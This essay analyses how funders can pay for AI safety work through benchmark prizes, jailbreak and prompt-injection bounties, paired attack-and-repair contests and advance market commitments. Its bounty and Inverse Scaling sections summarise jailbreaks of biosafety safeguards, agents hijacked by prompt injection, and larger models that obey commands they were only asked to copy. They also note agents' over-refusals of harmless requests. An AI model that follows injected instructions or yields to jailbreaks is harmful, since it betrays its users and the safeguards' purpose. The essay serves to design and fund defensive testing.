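Two separate scores fit the SafeBench rule well, but people may combine them. Suppose a well-defended agent completes 76% of its tasks and resists 95% of attacks, while a more capable agent with no special defence completes 98% and resists 75%. Their averages are 85.5 and 86.5, so the second agent ranks higher even though attacks on it succeed five times as often. Hendrycks's own guidance makes this more likely, because in it he advises benchmark designers to average their subcategories into one overall number so that more researchers will use the test. Ranking agents on security alone, provided they meet a minimum level of usefulness, would also give a single number.

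### When a test of dangerous skills helps

Developers often adapt ordinary capability tests to look for risks. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of testing whether a chatbot can correctly explain particular virology experiments. This is still a capability test, and its value for safety depends on what people do with the result.

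One use of a hacking benchmark is as a warning. If a new model solves many more hacking tasks than the last one, its developer can strengthen the safeguards before releasing it, and a government can prepare for more attacks. This works without anyone trying to raise the score. A close correlation with general capability isn't a defect here either, because hacking skill growing with general capability is the reason to keep testing. But somebody has to act on the warning. When Cybench won, the US and UK government AI institutes and Anthropic were already using it to evaluate models.

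A developer can also try to lower the score, for instance by removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The benchmark then rewards a safety method, provided the model still performs well on ordinary tasks.

The danger is that developers will want scores on a safety benchmark to go up. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* begins with AI's "enormous promise for cybersecurity" and presents Cybench as a way to find out how well AI is doing, before discussing its use in assessing risk. Both descriptions are accurate because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. A company can therefore advertise a high Cybench score while also reporting it as a hazard.

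The other dangerous-skill winners differ in how much developers would want to do well on them. Security companies would pay for an agent that can exploit web flaws, and biologists for an assistant that spots mistakes in protocols. It's harder to think of customers for a model that is better at recognising its own situation, so developers seem less likely to target the Situational Awareness Dataset.

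Some features that help a benchmark warn of dangerous capabilities also make it useful for training models. Cybench breaks its challenges into smaller steps, which lets researchers see where a model gets stuck, but a developer could also use those steps to teach the model. The SafeBench rules allowed the organisers to decide case by case whether to publish data on dangerous capabilities, but the code and datasets for all eight winners are public. To reduce this risk, an organiser could pay for a benchmark and give the hidden part of it to government testers, though that would make outside checks harder.

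A test like Cybench can also warn of growing hacking skill for only a limited time. Once a model solves all 40 of its tasks, the score can't rise any further, however much better later models become at hacking. A full score on any test of dangerous skills therefore can't rule out a higher level of skill. *Devising ML Metrics* recommends designing benchmarks that never need updating, but it also acknowledges that researchers may solve a benchmark without solving the underlying problem, and will then need a new one.

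### Paying for tasks that larger models fail

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, avoided paying for such skills. Its organisers, mostly at New York University, wanted tasks that showed inverse scaling, on which language models do worse as they get larger or train on more data. Developers train these models to predict text, and better prediction usually improves performance on other tasks. When it worsens performance, the training goal conflicts with what people want from the model. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize* proposed that such cases are often signs of an alignment failure.

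Such tasks appeal to safety funders because they are chosen so that more capable models do worse, which means a developer can't improve on them just by building a bigger model.

The organisers had to exclude some easy ways of meeting the criterion. Larger models write better propaganda when asked, so a benchmark that counted good propaganda as a failure would show inverse scaling. In their announcement, they ruled out most tasks of this kind as unsurprising. A hacking test that counted failure as safe would have had a similar problem, so Cybench would probably have been a poor fit.

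Another trick is to mark wrong answers as correct. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' own account, points out that swapping the labels on a set of true-or-false questions would almost certainly make larger models score worse. The organisers therefore paid crowdworkers to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and the workers agreed with the labels at least 98% of the time.

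Each entry needed at least 300 examples, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. Entrants could have searched for examples that happened to confuse GPT-3, so the organisers also ran each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. A task that showed no inverse scaling on those models was not supposed to win a prize. A grand prize winner had to get steadily harder for larger models in every public and private series tested.

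The $250,000 pool allowed for ten third prizes of $5,000 each, five second prizes of $20,000 each and a grand prize of $100,000. The contest had two rounds, and first-round entrants could use reviewers' comments to improve their tasks for the second. The organisers received 99 submissions, including some resubmissions, and gave 11 third prizes, one more than planned, for a total of $55,000. They awarded no second prizes or grand prize, mainly because many tasks showed the trend without showing convincingly that failure would have serious consequences outside the test.

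Using a fixed standard was sensible, because a contest that promised its largest prize to the best entry would have had to pay $100,000 for something like a rounding exercise. But the result also suggests that tasks with both inverse scaling and practical importance are hard to find.

### What the winning tasks had in common

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by four suspected causes. A model may follow what it memorised in training instead of the prompt, or imitate mistakes common in human writing. It may also do an easier task that resembles the real one, or pick up a misleading pattern from correct worked examples. The last column of the table shows what happened when Google researchers later tried the tasks on PaLM, a larger family of models.

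| Winning task | What the model has to do | Suspected cause of failure | Trend with PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | Memorised text | Down, then up |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Memorised text | Down, then up |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Memorised text | Down |
| Prompt Injection | Copy out a command without obeying it | Memorised text | Down |
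| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid logical argument | Imitated mistakes | Down, then up |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Easier task | Down |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | Easier task | Down, then up |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Easier task | Down, then up |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Easier task | Down |
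| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples | Down, then up |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after many with the same answer | Misleading examples | Up |

Small models often scored higher than larger ones without being able to do the task. One NeQA question is what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models can't follow the format, so they answer at random and are right about half the time. Larger models have learned that a beagle is a dog but fail to account for the "not", so they confidently choose "dog".

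A simple calculation shows how the trend can later turn round. Suppose a model does the real task on a share t of the questions, does the easier one on a share d and therefore gets them wrong, and guesses between two options on the rest. Then

accuracy = t + ½(1 − t − d) = ½ + ½(t − d)

A small model with t and d both at 0 scores 50%, a medium-sized one with t = 0.1 and d = 0.6 scores 25%, and a large one with t = 0.8 and d = 0.1 scores 85%. Both skills come from greater capability, but models acquire the easier one first. In a contest that tested only small and medium-sized models, scores would fall steadily with size and the task would win a prize.

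Modus Tollens, which asks whether a conclusion follows from two statements, has a more basic flaw in that the right answer to every example is "yes". Small models scored near 100% and larger ones near 0%. A reader commenting on *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* noticed that a program could get full marks by always answering "yes". McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and think it explains why scores were so extreme. Half the examples should have had "no" as the answer, and a few deliberately worthless entries would have exposed the problem before the prize was awarded.

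### The trends that reversed

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran all 11 winning tasks with the original prompts on PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose as model size increased, and on Repetitive Algebra it improved with size.

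The criterion that larger models do worse was out of date almost at once. Google had published its paper on PaLM in April 2022, two months before the contest opened. By the time the organisers announced the second-round winners, they could cite reversals of the trend in two of the four tasks that had won the first round. They had held back private models, but these were not enough larger than the public ones to reveal the reversals.

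GPT-4 then did well on Into the Unknown, another of the four tasks that still showed inverse scaling, and it did nearly perfectly on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra. On Memo Trap, however, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

McKenzie and colleagues dispute how many tasks had reversed. Wei and colleagues counted a task as U-shaped if performance eventually turned upward, but on four of those tasks (Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA and Modus Tollens) the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. If those four count as inverse, eight of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling with the larger model; under Wei and colleagues' definition, four did. Wei and colleagues agree that a U-shape doesn't mean a task is solved, since even the best model was close to chance on some U-shaped tasks.

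Wei and colleagues also found that adding a single worked example to the prompt made all four remaining inverse trends flat or U-shaped. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size answered almost every Modus Tollens question correctly. Today's reasoning models work through problems step by step without an example, so the original results are probably a poor guide to how they would do.

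Judging by the PaLM results, an organiser can't reliably predict which tasks will last from the suspected cause of models' failures. McKenzie and colleagues thought that failures caused by easier tasks and misleading examples were the most likely to reverse, and found the other two kinds harder to predict. Performance turned upward on two of the four tasks that contained an easier task, and on two of the four that depended on memorised text. Both tasks with misleading examples improved, as expected, but two tasks are too few to confirm the theory.

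### Prompt injection and other later evidence

The organisers made one firmer forecast, that models would probably keep getting more vulnerable to prompt injection as they grew, because training didn't teach them to distinguish their instructions from the text they were reading. The contest results supported this. Very small models couldn't do the copying task, and performance improved with size up to a point. Beyond that, larger models increasingly followed the command they were supposed to copy.

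But some of this effect came from the wording. A commenter on the announcement found that one OpenAI model did the task perfectly when the final sentence began with a lower-case letter, as the earlier examples had. Replacing "sentences" with "inputs" in the instructions also fixed the problem.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a better picture of modern systems. It reports on a competition in which people spent a month attacking agents built on 22 leading models. They made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. The Center for AI Safety described the weaknesses as "largely independent of model scale". So the forecast of steady decline doesn't seem to have held, but making models larger hasn't solved the problem either.

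For a safety funder, a flat trend is nearly as good as a falling one, because in both cases a developer gains nothing by scaling up. The Inverse Scaling Prize's judging guide, however, put flat trends in the "no prize" column. A rule that larger models must not do noticeably better would have let in more entries, and perhaps more important ones, but it would also have needed a check that the models weren't all guessing.

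The 2022 announcement used TruthfulQA as an example of possible inverse scaling, because larger models had repeated more falsehoods. In Ren and colleagues' 2024 results, the trend was the opposite. Model size may not fully explain the change. McKenzie and colleagues note that training on human feedback had already reversed the trend for common misconceptions, and Ren and colleagues tested chat models, which also go through that sort of training.

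Inverse scaling still occurs. In ordinary benchmarks, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems on which larger open models did worse than smaller ones. These made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. The paper reports a very large average gap, but part of it arises because the average covers only problems on which larger models did worse. These scattered problems are also much less serious than the failures the grand prize was meant to find.

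The meaning of "larger" has changed too. Developers now improve models partly by letting them reason for longer before they answer, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning makes a model less accurate. A benchmark could meet a rule based on parameter counts but fail one based on reasoning time, or the other way round. Organisers have to decide which kinds of scale their rules cover, and may have to add new ones later.

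### Holding back part of the prize

The obvious remedy is to test the winners again on models that didn't exist when they won, and to pay part of the prize only if they still meet the criterion. Suppose an organiser holds back half of a $50,000 prize for two years. If an entrant thinks the benchmark has a chance q of passing the later test, the prize is worth

50,000 × (½ + ½q)

If q is 4/11, the share of winning tasks that stayed inverse on PaLM by the stricter count, the expected payment is about $34,000. The organiser would have to raise the prize to about $73,000 to make entering as attractive as before. An entrant sure of passing would then expect the full $73,000, and one sure of failing about $37,000. The extra money would go to people who had thought about whether the next generation of models would make their benchmark useless.

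Many payments would depend on the wording of the later test. With the more generous count, q is 8/11 and the original prize is worth about $43,000. An organiser should say in advance whether a task fails when the trend turns upward or only when the largest model overtakes the smallest, and should have someone try the definition on old data first. The organiser also needs access to new models. Anthropic and DeepMind ran the private tests for the Inverse Scaling Prize, and the original arrangement could include an agreement to do so again.

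Judges who test a benchmark on later models can end up penalizing it for having improved safety. If developers use a prompt injection benchmark to design a real defence and build it into their next models, those models will do better on it, and a simple comparison of old and new models would make the benchmark look like a measure of capability. It is fairer to compare models of different sizes that had the same safety training. If developers won't share enough about their training to allow this, the judges will have to use discretion, which entrants may reasonably distrust.

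SafeBench could have used a similar arrangement with different conditions. For AgentDojo, the second payment might depend on whether better defences still raised security more than better models did. For Cybench, it would make more sense for the payment to depend on whether testers had used the results to make any decisions, and whether the strongest models still couldn't solve some of its tasks.

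Winners who wait for their money also have to trust that the funder will still have it. In 2022 the Center for AI Safety offered up to $500,000 for benchmark ideas, using money from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Entries were due to stay open until August 2023, but FTX collapsed in November 2022. A commenter on the center's announcement later told a would-be entrant that the competition had been cancelled, apparently because it had lost its funding. An organiser who plans to delay payments for two years should put the money in escrow before the contest opens.

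## Bounties for finding failures in a fixed system

A sponsor offering a bounty for failures names an existing system and pays people who can make it misbehave. This is more immediate than designing a benchmark, which requires guessing what developers will do with it years later. Deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses is called red-teaming.

### The payment cycle

The sponsor first fixes the system and defines what counts as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) limited testing to GPT-5.5 in one desktop application. It defined a failure as a single prompt that got the model to answer five set biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Such a prompt is called a universal jailbreak because it defeats a model's safeguards across many questions.

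A finder then submits a failure, and a verifier tries to reproduce it. Language models don't give the same answer every time, so the rules have to say how often an attack must work. The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March requires attacks that hijack an AI agent to succeed at least half the time. With only a few test runs, the verifier can misjudge an attack. If the verifier makes ten runs and requires at least five successes, an attack that works 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of passing, and one that works half the time has about a 38% chance of failing. A high threshold also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

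Payment depends on severity, novelty or who finds the failure first. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first complete jailbreak of GPT-5.5, with smaller awards at its discretion. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, with the amount depending on how detailed and accurate the model's harmful answers are. Paying only the first finder costs less, but it gives someone who finds a different method little reason to report it.

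When a bounty covers one particular system, nobody can win it by entering a more capable model, but finders can still use a stronger AI to search for failures. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker substantially outperformed human red-teamers on data from a 2025 contest. The sponsor can also waste the reports it pays for by blocking each reported case without learning anything that would protect the system against the next one.

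### The Gray Swan contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run the largest public contests of this kind. Its month-long challenge with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025 drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Participants tried to make AI agents break specific rules in 44 simulated scenarios. Automated judges checked each attempt, and participants could appeal to experts at the institute.

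Gray Swan (2025) awarded $171,800 to 161 of almost 2,000 participants. That is less than $3 for each of the 62,000 successful attacks. Some of the money went to people who flagged over-refusals, where an agent refused a harmless request, so the contest also produced some evidence about usefulness.

The top five participants each had 924 unique successes, so speed decided their order. They had probably broken all 21 models in all 44 scenarios, which would give 924 successes. The person in fourth place earned the most money, $9,262 compared with the first-place finisher's $7,332, because other prizes rewarded achievements such as being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario.

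Attackers succeeded in 1.47% of chats with the most robust model and 6.49% with the least robust. Larger models were not always more robust. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, yet attackers succeeded slightly more often with it (2.58% compared with 2.41%).

In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). A person has to operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as production agent harnesses, the software that runs agents in real products.

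Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. So a larger prize may attract only the same few experts.

### Developers' bounties on their own safeguards

Anthropic's bounties have tested successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In the first round, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all of them. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025, when it tested safeguards it hadn't yet deployed, and the maximum is now $35,000.

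OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. Its public Safety Bug Bounty covers hijacked agents and similar problems but excludes jailbreaks. According to Quinn, the public bounty pays at most $7,500.

OpenAI pays more for ordinary security flaws. It rewarded 409 of them through its security bounty between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that an exceptional critical flaw can now earn a base payment of $100,000, and that good reports earn a multiplier because they help engineers develop a fix.

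### What higher rewards buy

The best evidence on bounty prices comes from July 2024, when Google raised the maximum reward for the most serious tier from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier's rewards unchanged. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct vulnerabilities that Google confirmed each month from January 2023 to December 2024. In the programme that raised its rewards, 487 researchers found 957 vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues compared it with two other Google programmes whose posted rewards hadn't changed, and which had 367 vulnerabilities in total.

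They summarised the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in vulnerabilities found divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 would mean that doubling payments doubled the number found.

| Vulnerabilities | Monthly average before | Monthly average after | Change in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
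| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5 | 4.7 | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For the top tier, which covers systems with global impact, the monthly average rose by 3.0 and the elasticity was 7.24. The interval ran from 2.20 to 32.44, so the exact elasticity is very uncertain, but the increase is hard to dismiss. Higher rewards seem to have brought better reports and more attention to the most important targets. The number of severe vulnerabilities responded much less, which complicates the claim that higher rewards improve quality.

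Wang and colleagues also tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, after allowing for existing trends. They found a statistically significant jump of 2.3 a month for the top tier. For all vulnerabilities the estimate was 10, with an interval from −8 to 28, so they couldn't establish that the reward caused the overall rise. When they left out vulnerabilities in Google's cloud products, the overall rise disappeared, but the rise in top-tier and high-merit vulnerabilities remained.

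The extra vulnerabilities were expensive. Multiplying the averages gives total payments of about $53,000 a month before the change and $202,000 after it, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional vulnerability. Google had to pay the higher rates even for vulnerabilities that people would have reported anyway. A sponsor can limit this cost by raising rewards only for the kind of report it wants more of.

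The number of new researchers joining each month stayed about the same, although a small group of newcomers was unusually productive. A safety funder that wants to train new people would probably need to pay for that separately.

The market has changed since these results. Wang and colleagues ended their study period at the end of 2024, partly because AI-written reports became common in 2025. In October 2026 Google's open-source programme, one of the study's two comparison programmes, temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, as SecurityWeek noted. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes technology companies struggling to pick out real vulnerabilities from many poorly researched AI reports.

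### Counting failures rewards repetition

If a sponsor pays for each success, a finder with one good technique has an incentive to use it everywhere before looking for another. In a later Gray Swan contest, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that some strategies worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios, so the number of successes greatly overstates the number of distinct weaknesses.

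*PIPETTE* (2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks helps defenders. Its researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 tasks, then retrained the model separately on each tool's attacks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. New attacks then hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 hard test tasks, compared with 11 for the other model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The test was small, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think this happened partly because the tools kept rewording a few tricks.

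Sponsors can change what they pay for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. Other entrants could take the prize by finding a shorter one. A sponsor could also pay $1,000 for the first use of a technique and halve the payment with each repeat ($500, then $250), so that no technique cost more than $2,000 in total.

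But somebody has to decide when two attacks use the same technique. Google's reviewers treat reports as duplicates if they trace back to the same underlying problem, but tracing them is easier in ordinary software than in a language model. Comparing the attacks' wording doesn't work well, since an attacker can make an old attack look new with trivial changes. A more useful test is whether one repair stops both attacks, though the sponsor can't apply this test until somebody has built the repair.

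### Secrecy

Anthropic's bounty requires a non-disclosure agreement that covers the test questions, details of the safeguards, and even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's biology programme also requires a non-disclosure agreement. If a charity paid for such a bounty, one company would get nearly all the knowledge it produced.

The companies have a good reason for some of this secrecy, since a published jailbreak for biological weapons could help somebody build a weapon, but that doesn't justify keeping everything secret. Gray Swan gave the sponsoring developers the full data from its 2025 challenge and planned to release test cases alongside a private leaderboard. After the later contest, the organisers published the testing environment and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model, that hadn't worked on any closed model. A funder could require a company to publish how many people tried,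 how long they took, how many succeeded and when it fixed each problem, none of which would reveal how an attack worked.

Many companies outside these bounty programs have weaker arrangements for handling reports of failures. Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established process for disclosure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have warned that companies without sound processes might mishandle reports of bypassed safeguards, according to Professional Security.

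### Finding a failure doesn't fix it

In 2023 OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bounty, saying they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Its 2026 programme accepts some safety problems but still reflects that concern. OpenAI considers rewarding flaws outside the listed categories only if there is a direct path to harm and a discrete step that would fix them. This rule makes the bounty easier to run but could exclude the failures that most need research.

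Even ordinary software flaws can go unfixed for a long time. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports on flaws in software built around an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The five flaws that the researchers had identified publicly had fixes, but many of the dozens they had disclosed privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have hurried the developers, or the researchers may have waited for fixes before publishing.

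Anthropic's bounties show that findings can contribute to a general defence. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It then built a new generation of classifiers and kept inviting people to attack its safeguards. But this depended on the company's willingness to fix the failures, because a bounty that pays only finders gives outsiders no reason to work on a defence.

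### Paying finders and fixers together

A sponsor could offer a second payment for repairs. After the first round of attacks, defenders would receive some of the failures and propose changes to the same system. New finders would then attack each repaired version, as well as the original, with equal time and computing power. If they break b scenarios in the repaired system and b₀ in the original, the defender's payment could be

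payment = V × (1 − b/b₀)

where V is the full prize. The defender would get nothing if b exceeded b₀ or if the system fell below a usefulness floor set at its original performance, with a small allowance for measurement error. Testing the original again matters because the new finders may be better or worse than the first group.

Suppose V is $100,000 and the new finders break 30 of 100 scenarios in the original system, which completes 90% of its ordinary tasks.

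| Repair | First-round attacks blocked | Scenarios broken by new finders | Ordinary tasks completed | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block each reported prompt | 100% | 27 | 90% | $10,000 |
| Check every action against the user's request | 85% | 9 | 90% | $70,000 |
| Stop whenever anything looks suspicious | 100% | 3 | 62% | $0 |

A contest that tested repairs only against the original attacks would have ranked the best repair last. It is hard for a repair to withstand new finders, since *The Attacker Moves Second* found that attackers could get past published defences by adapting to them.

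The rules would have to fix which models defenders can use. Otherwise a defender could guard the system with a much stronger model, and the prize would again pay for capability.

Finders and defenders might also collude. In this example, each additional broken scenario costs the defender about $3,300, so if finders earn $500 for breaking one, a defender could pay them more than that to stay quiet and still save money. The sponsor could make this harder by hiding which defender made each repair and assigning several independent finders to it. First-round finders might also save their best attacks for the second round, so the sponsor should pay at least as much for a new technique in the first round as in the second.

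*PIPETTE* tests this idea on a small scale. The researchers rewarded their attack tool for finding new techniques, then trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request. Zorz reports that attackers who kept adapting for around 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks on the three models tested this way. One hardened model completed 64.95% of its ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, so it hadn't become safer by refusing to work. However, the same team built the defence and chose the attackers. In a paired bounty, the new finders would be strangers with money at stake, and they might well succeed on more than 10% of the tasks.

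## Advance market commitments for safety products

A bounty needs a system that people can attack, but some products a safety funder might want don't exist yet, such as a device that shows what a data centre is doing with its chips. Companies are unlikely to develop such a product unless they expect customers. An advance market commitment (AMC) gives them a reason to expect customers, because the funder commits in advance to pay for each unit sold. A developer earns nothing from a prototype that nobody buys.

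### Why a promise helps

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, explain advance market commitments through the hold-up problem. A firm has to pay for research and factories before it can negotiate a price. It can't get that money back, so a buyer with enough bargaining power can push the price down towards the cost of making one more unit. A firm that expects this builds too little capacity or never starts. A safety device for data centres could easily have this problem, because it would have few buyers: some AI companies, the operators who house their chips, and perhaps governments.

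A commitment has five parts, and the pneumococcal vaccine commitment used all of them. Its terms are in *How it works* from Gavi, an alliance that helps low-income countries buy vaccines.

| Part | What it does | In the vaccine commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defines which products qualify | A target product profile, with an independent committee to judge each vaccine |
| Committed fund | Assures firms that the money will be there | $1.5 billion from donors, through the World Bank |
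| Top-up price | Helps firms recover research and factory costs | An extra $3.50 a dose on about a fifth of the doses |
| Buyer's own payment | Shows that somebody wants the product | A contribution from each country under Gavi's usual rules |
| Price cap | Keeps the product affordable after the top-ups end | $3.50 a dose for ten years |

The buyer's own payment looks like a minor detail, but for a product that nobody has invented yet it may matter most. Kremer and colleagues imagine a firm that can spend R on research and produce something useful, or spend nothing and produce something useless that still meets the specification. Let F be the fund, s the share of it that the firm wins in bargaining, and π the profit from the useful product without any fund. If the buyer pays nothing, the firm compares

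useful product: π + sF − R

useless product: sF

The fund appears on both lines and cancels out, so the firm does the research only if R ≤ π, when it would have done the research without the fund anyway. But if the buyer has to pay even a little, it refuses the useless product, which then earns nothing, so the firm does the research whenever R ≤ π + sF.

Kremer and colleagues call the buyer's payment a "kill switch". They don't trust the funder to refuse a useless product, because once the money can be spent only for this purpose, the funder and the firm can both gain by approving a bad product and splitting the fund.

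### How much research the promise pays for

A simpler calculation shows how large a commitment has to be. Suppose a firm's research succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the firm sells Q units at price P, and each costs k to make, so it earns Q(P − k) before research costs. It has to spend R on research whether or not it succeeds. Its expected profit is p·Q(P − k) − R, so the project is worth starting only if

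p·Q(P − k) ≥ R

In a hypothetical commitment, a buyer promises to purchase 20,000 devices at $1,500 each, and each device costs $900 to make. The buyer would pay $30 million in total, of which $18 million covers manufacturing and $12 million is the firm's margin. If the firm puts its chance of success at 0.3, it will spend up to $3.6 million on research. If no firm succeeds, the buyer pays nothing.

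The limit changes quickly with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Most that one firm would spend on research |
|---|---|
| No change | $3.6 million |
| A rival has the same chance, and they split sales if both succeed | $3.1 million |
| Sales come after four years, and the firm wants a 15% annual return | $2.1 million |
| There is only a one-in-five chance that anyone will want the device | $0.7 million |

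A rival makes each firm a little more cautious but helps the funder, since the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 30% to 51% if their outcomes are independent. Weak demand is a far bigger problem, so a funder can't assume that promising a good price is enough when buyers may never appear.

If the research costs $10 million, the price in the original example has to rise to about $2,570, and the total to about $51 million. The funder won't know the true cost, and firms have an incentive to exaggerate it. In their companion paper, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (*Advance Market Commitments*, 2020) still argue for setting the price too high rather than too low when the product is very valuable. By one of their calculations, offering $3.50 for the vaccine was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that firms would refuse the lower price. The 4% figure depends on what else the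 donors could have done with the savings.

How the fund pays out also affects how quickly people get the product. If it adds a fixed amount to each sale until the money is gone, a firm with no competitors can build a small factory and collect the whole fund slowly. Kremer and colleagues show that when the remaining money earns interest for the fund, such a scheme gives that firm no extra reason to build capacity. They propose giving each firm a share of the fund in proportion to the annual supply it promises. Under the vaccine commitment, which used this rule, a manufacturer that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, could claim a quarter of the fund, or $375 million.

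### What did the vaccine commitment cause?

Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion in 2007, and the programme began in 2009. By 2016, according to Kremer and colleagues, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine and annual supply exceeded 160 million doses. They estimate that the vaccine had saved 700,000 lives by 2020 and that, at the initial prices, it prevented the loss of a healthy year of life for about $83. The vaccine was clearly worth buying, but the commitment's contribution is much less clear because, as they acknowledge, "we lack a valid counterfactual".

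The weakest claim made for the pneumococcal vaccine commitment is that it sped up research. One pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000, and versions covering the strains common in poorer countries were already in late trials when donors pledged the money. For this reason, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that campaigns for cheaper vaccines, argues in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that the choice of disease was a flaw from the outset. The final evaluation published by Gavi likewise found no evidence that the commitment had sped up products already in development, though the commitment did encourage multi-dose vials, which lowered costs.

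The evidence on supply is better. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine, which was covered by the commitment, with a rotavirus vaccine that Gavi bought over a similar period without one. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised at the slower rotavirus rate. However, the comparison uses only one other vaccine and was made by economists who had helped design the commitment, and an outside review in *Unjournal Evals* recommended further robustness checks. Gavi's evaluation used three other vaccines for comparison and also concluded that the commitment probably raised coverage, but it added that demand might have been high anyway because the disease is so common.

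Shortages still occurred, and MSF reports that they reached 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 and delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF also objects that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, the only suppliers until December 2019, and considers the price they received higher than necessary. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be compared with the lowest at which firms would have taken part, which can be well above manufacturing cost. But they concede that at least one of the two firms would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

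The vaccine commitment is decent evidence that a promise of sales can get factories built for a product that is nearly ready. But it provides hardly any evidence that such a promise can lead to an invention, which most proposals for AI safety would need.

### Buying carbon removal in advance

Frontier, a group of companies that buys carbon removal, backed less mature technology. It began in 2022 with $925 million from Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. Under its larger contracts, typically worth $10 million to $50 million, Frontier pays an agreed price for each ton only after the supplier removes it. Younger companies can get smaller sums upfront, so the programme combines pull funding with push funding.

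Frontier sets terms in each contract instead of announcing one price and quantity for all suppliers at the start. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* explains that the number of tons and their cost can't be known in advance, because Frontier chooses technologies for their long-term potential. Technical reviewers assess the suppliers. The drawback is that a company deciding whether to begin research can't look up the price it would receive.

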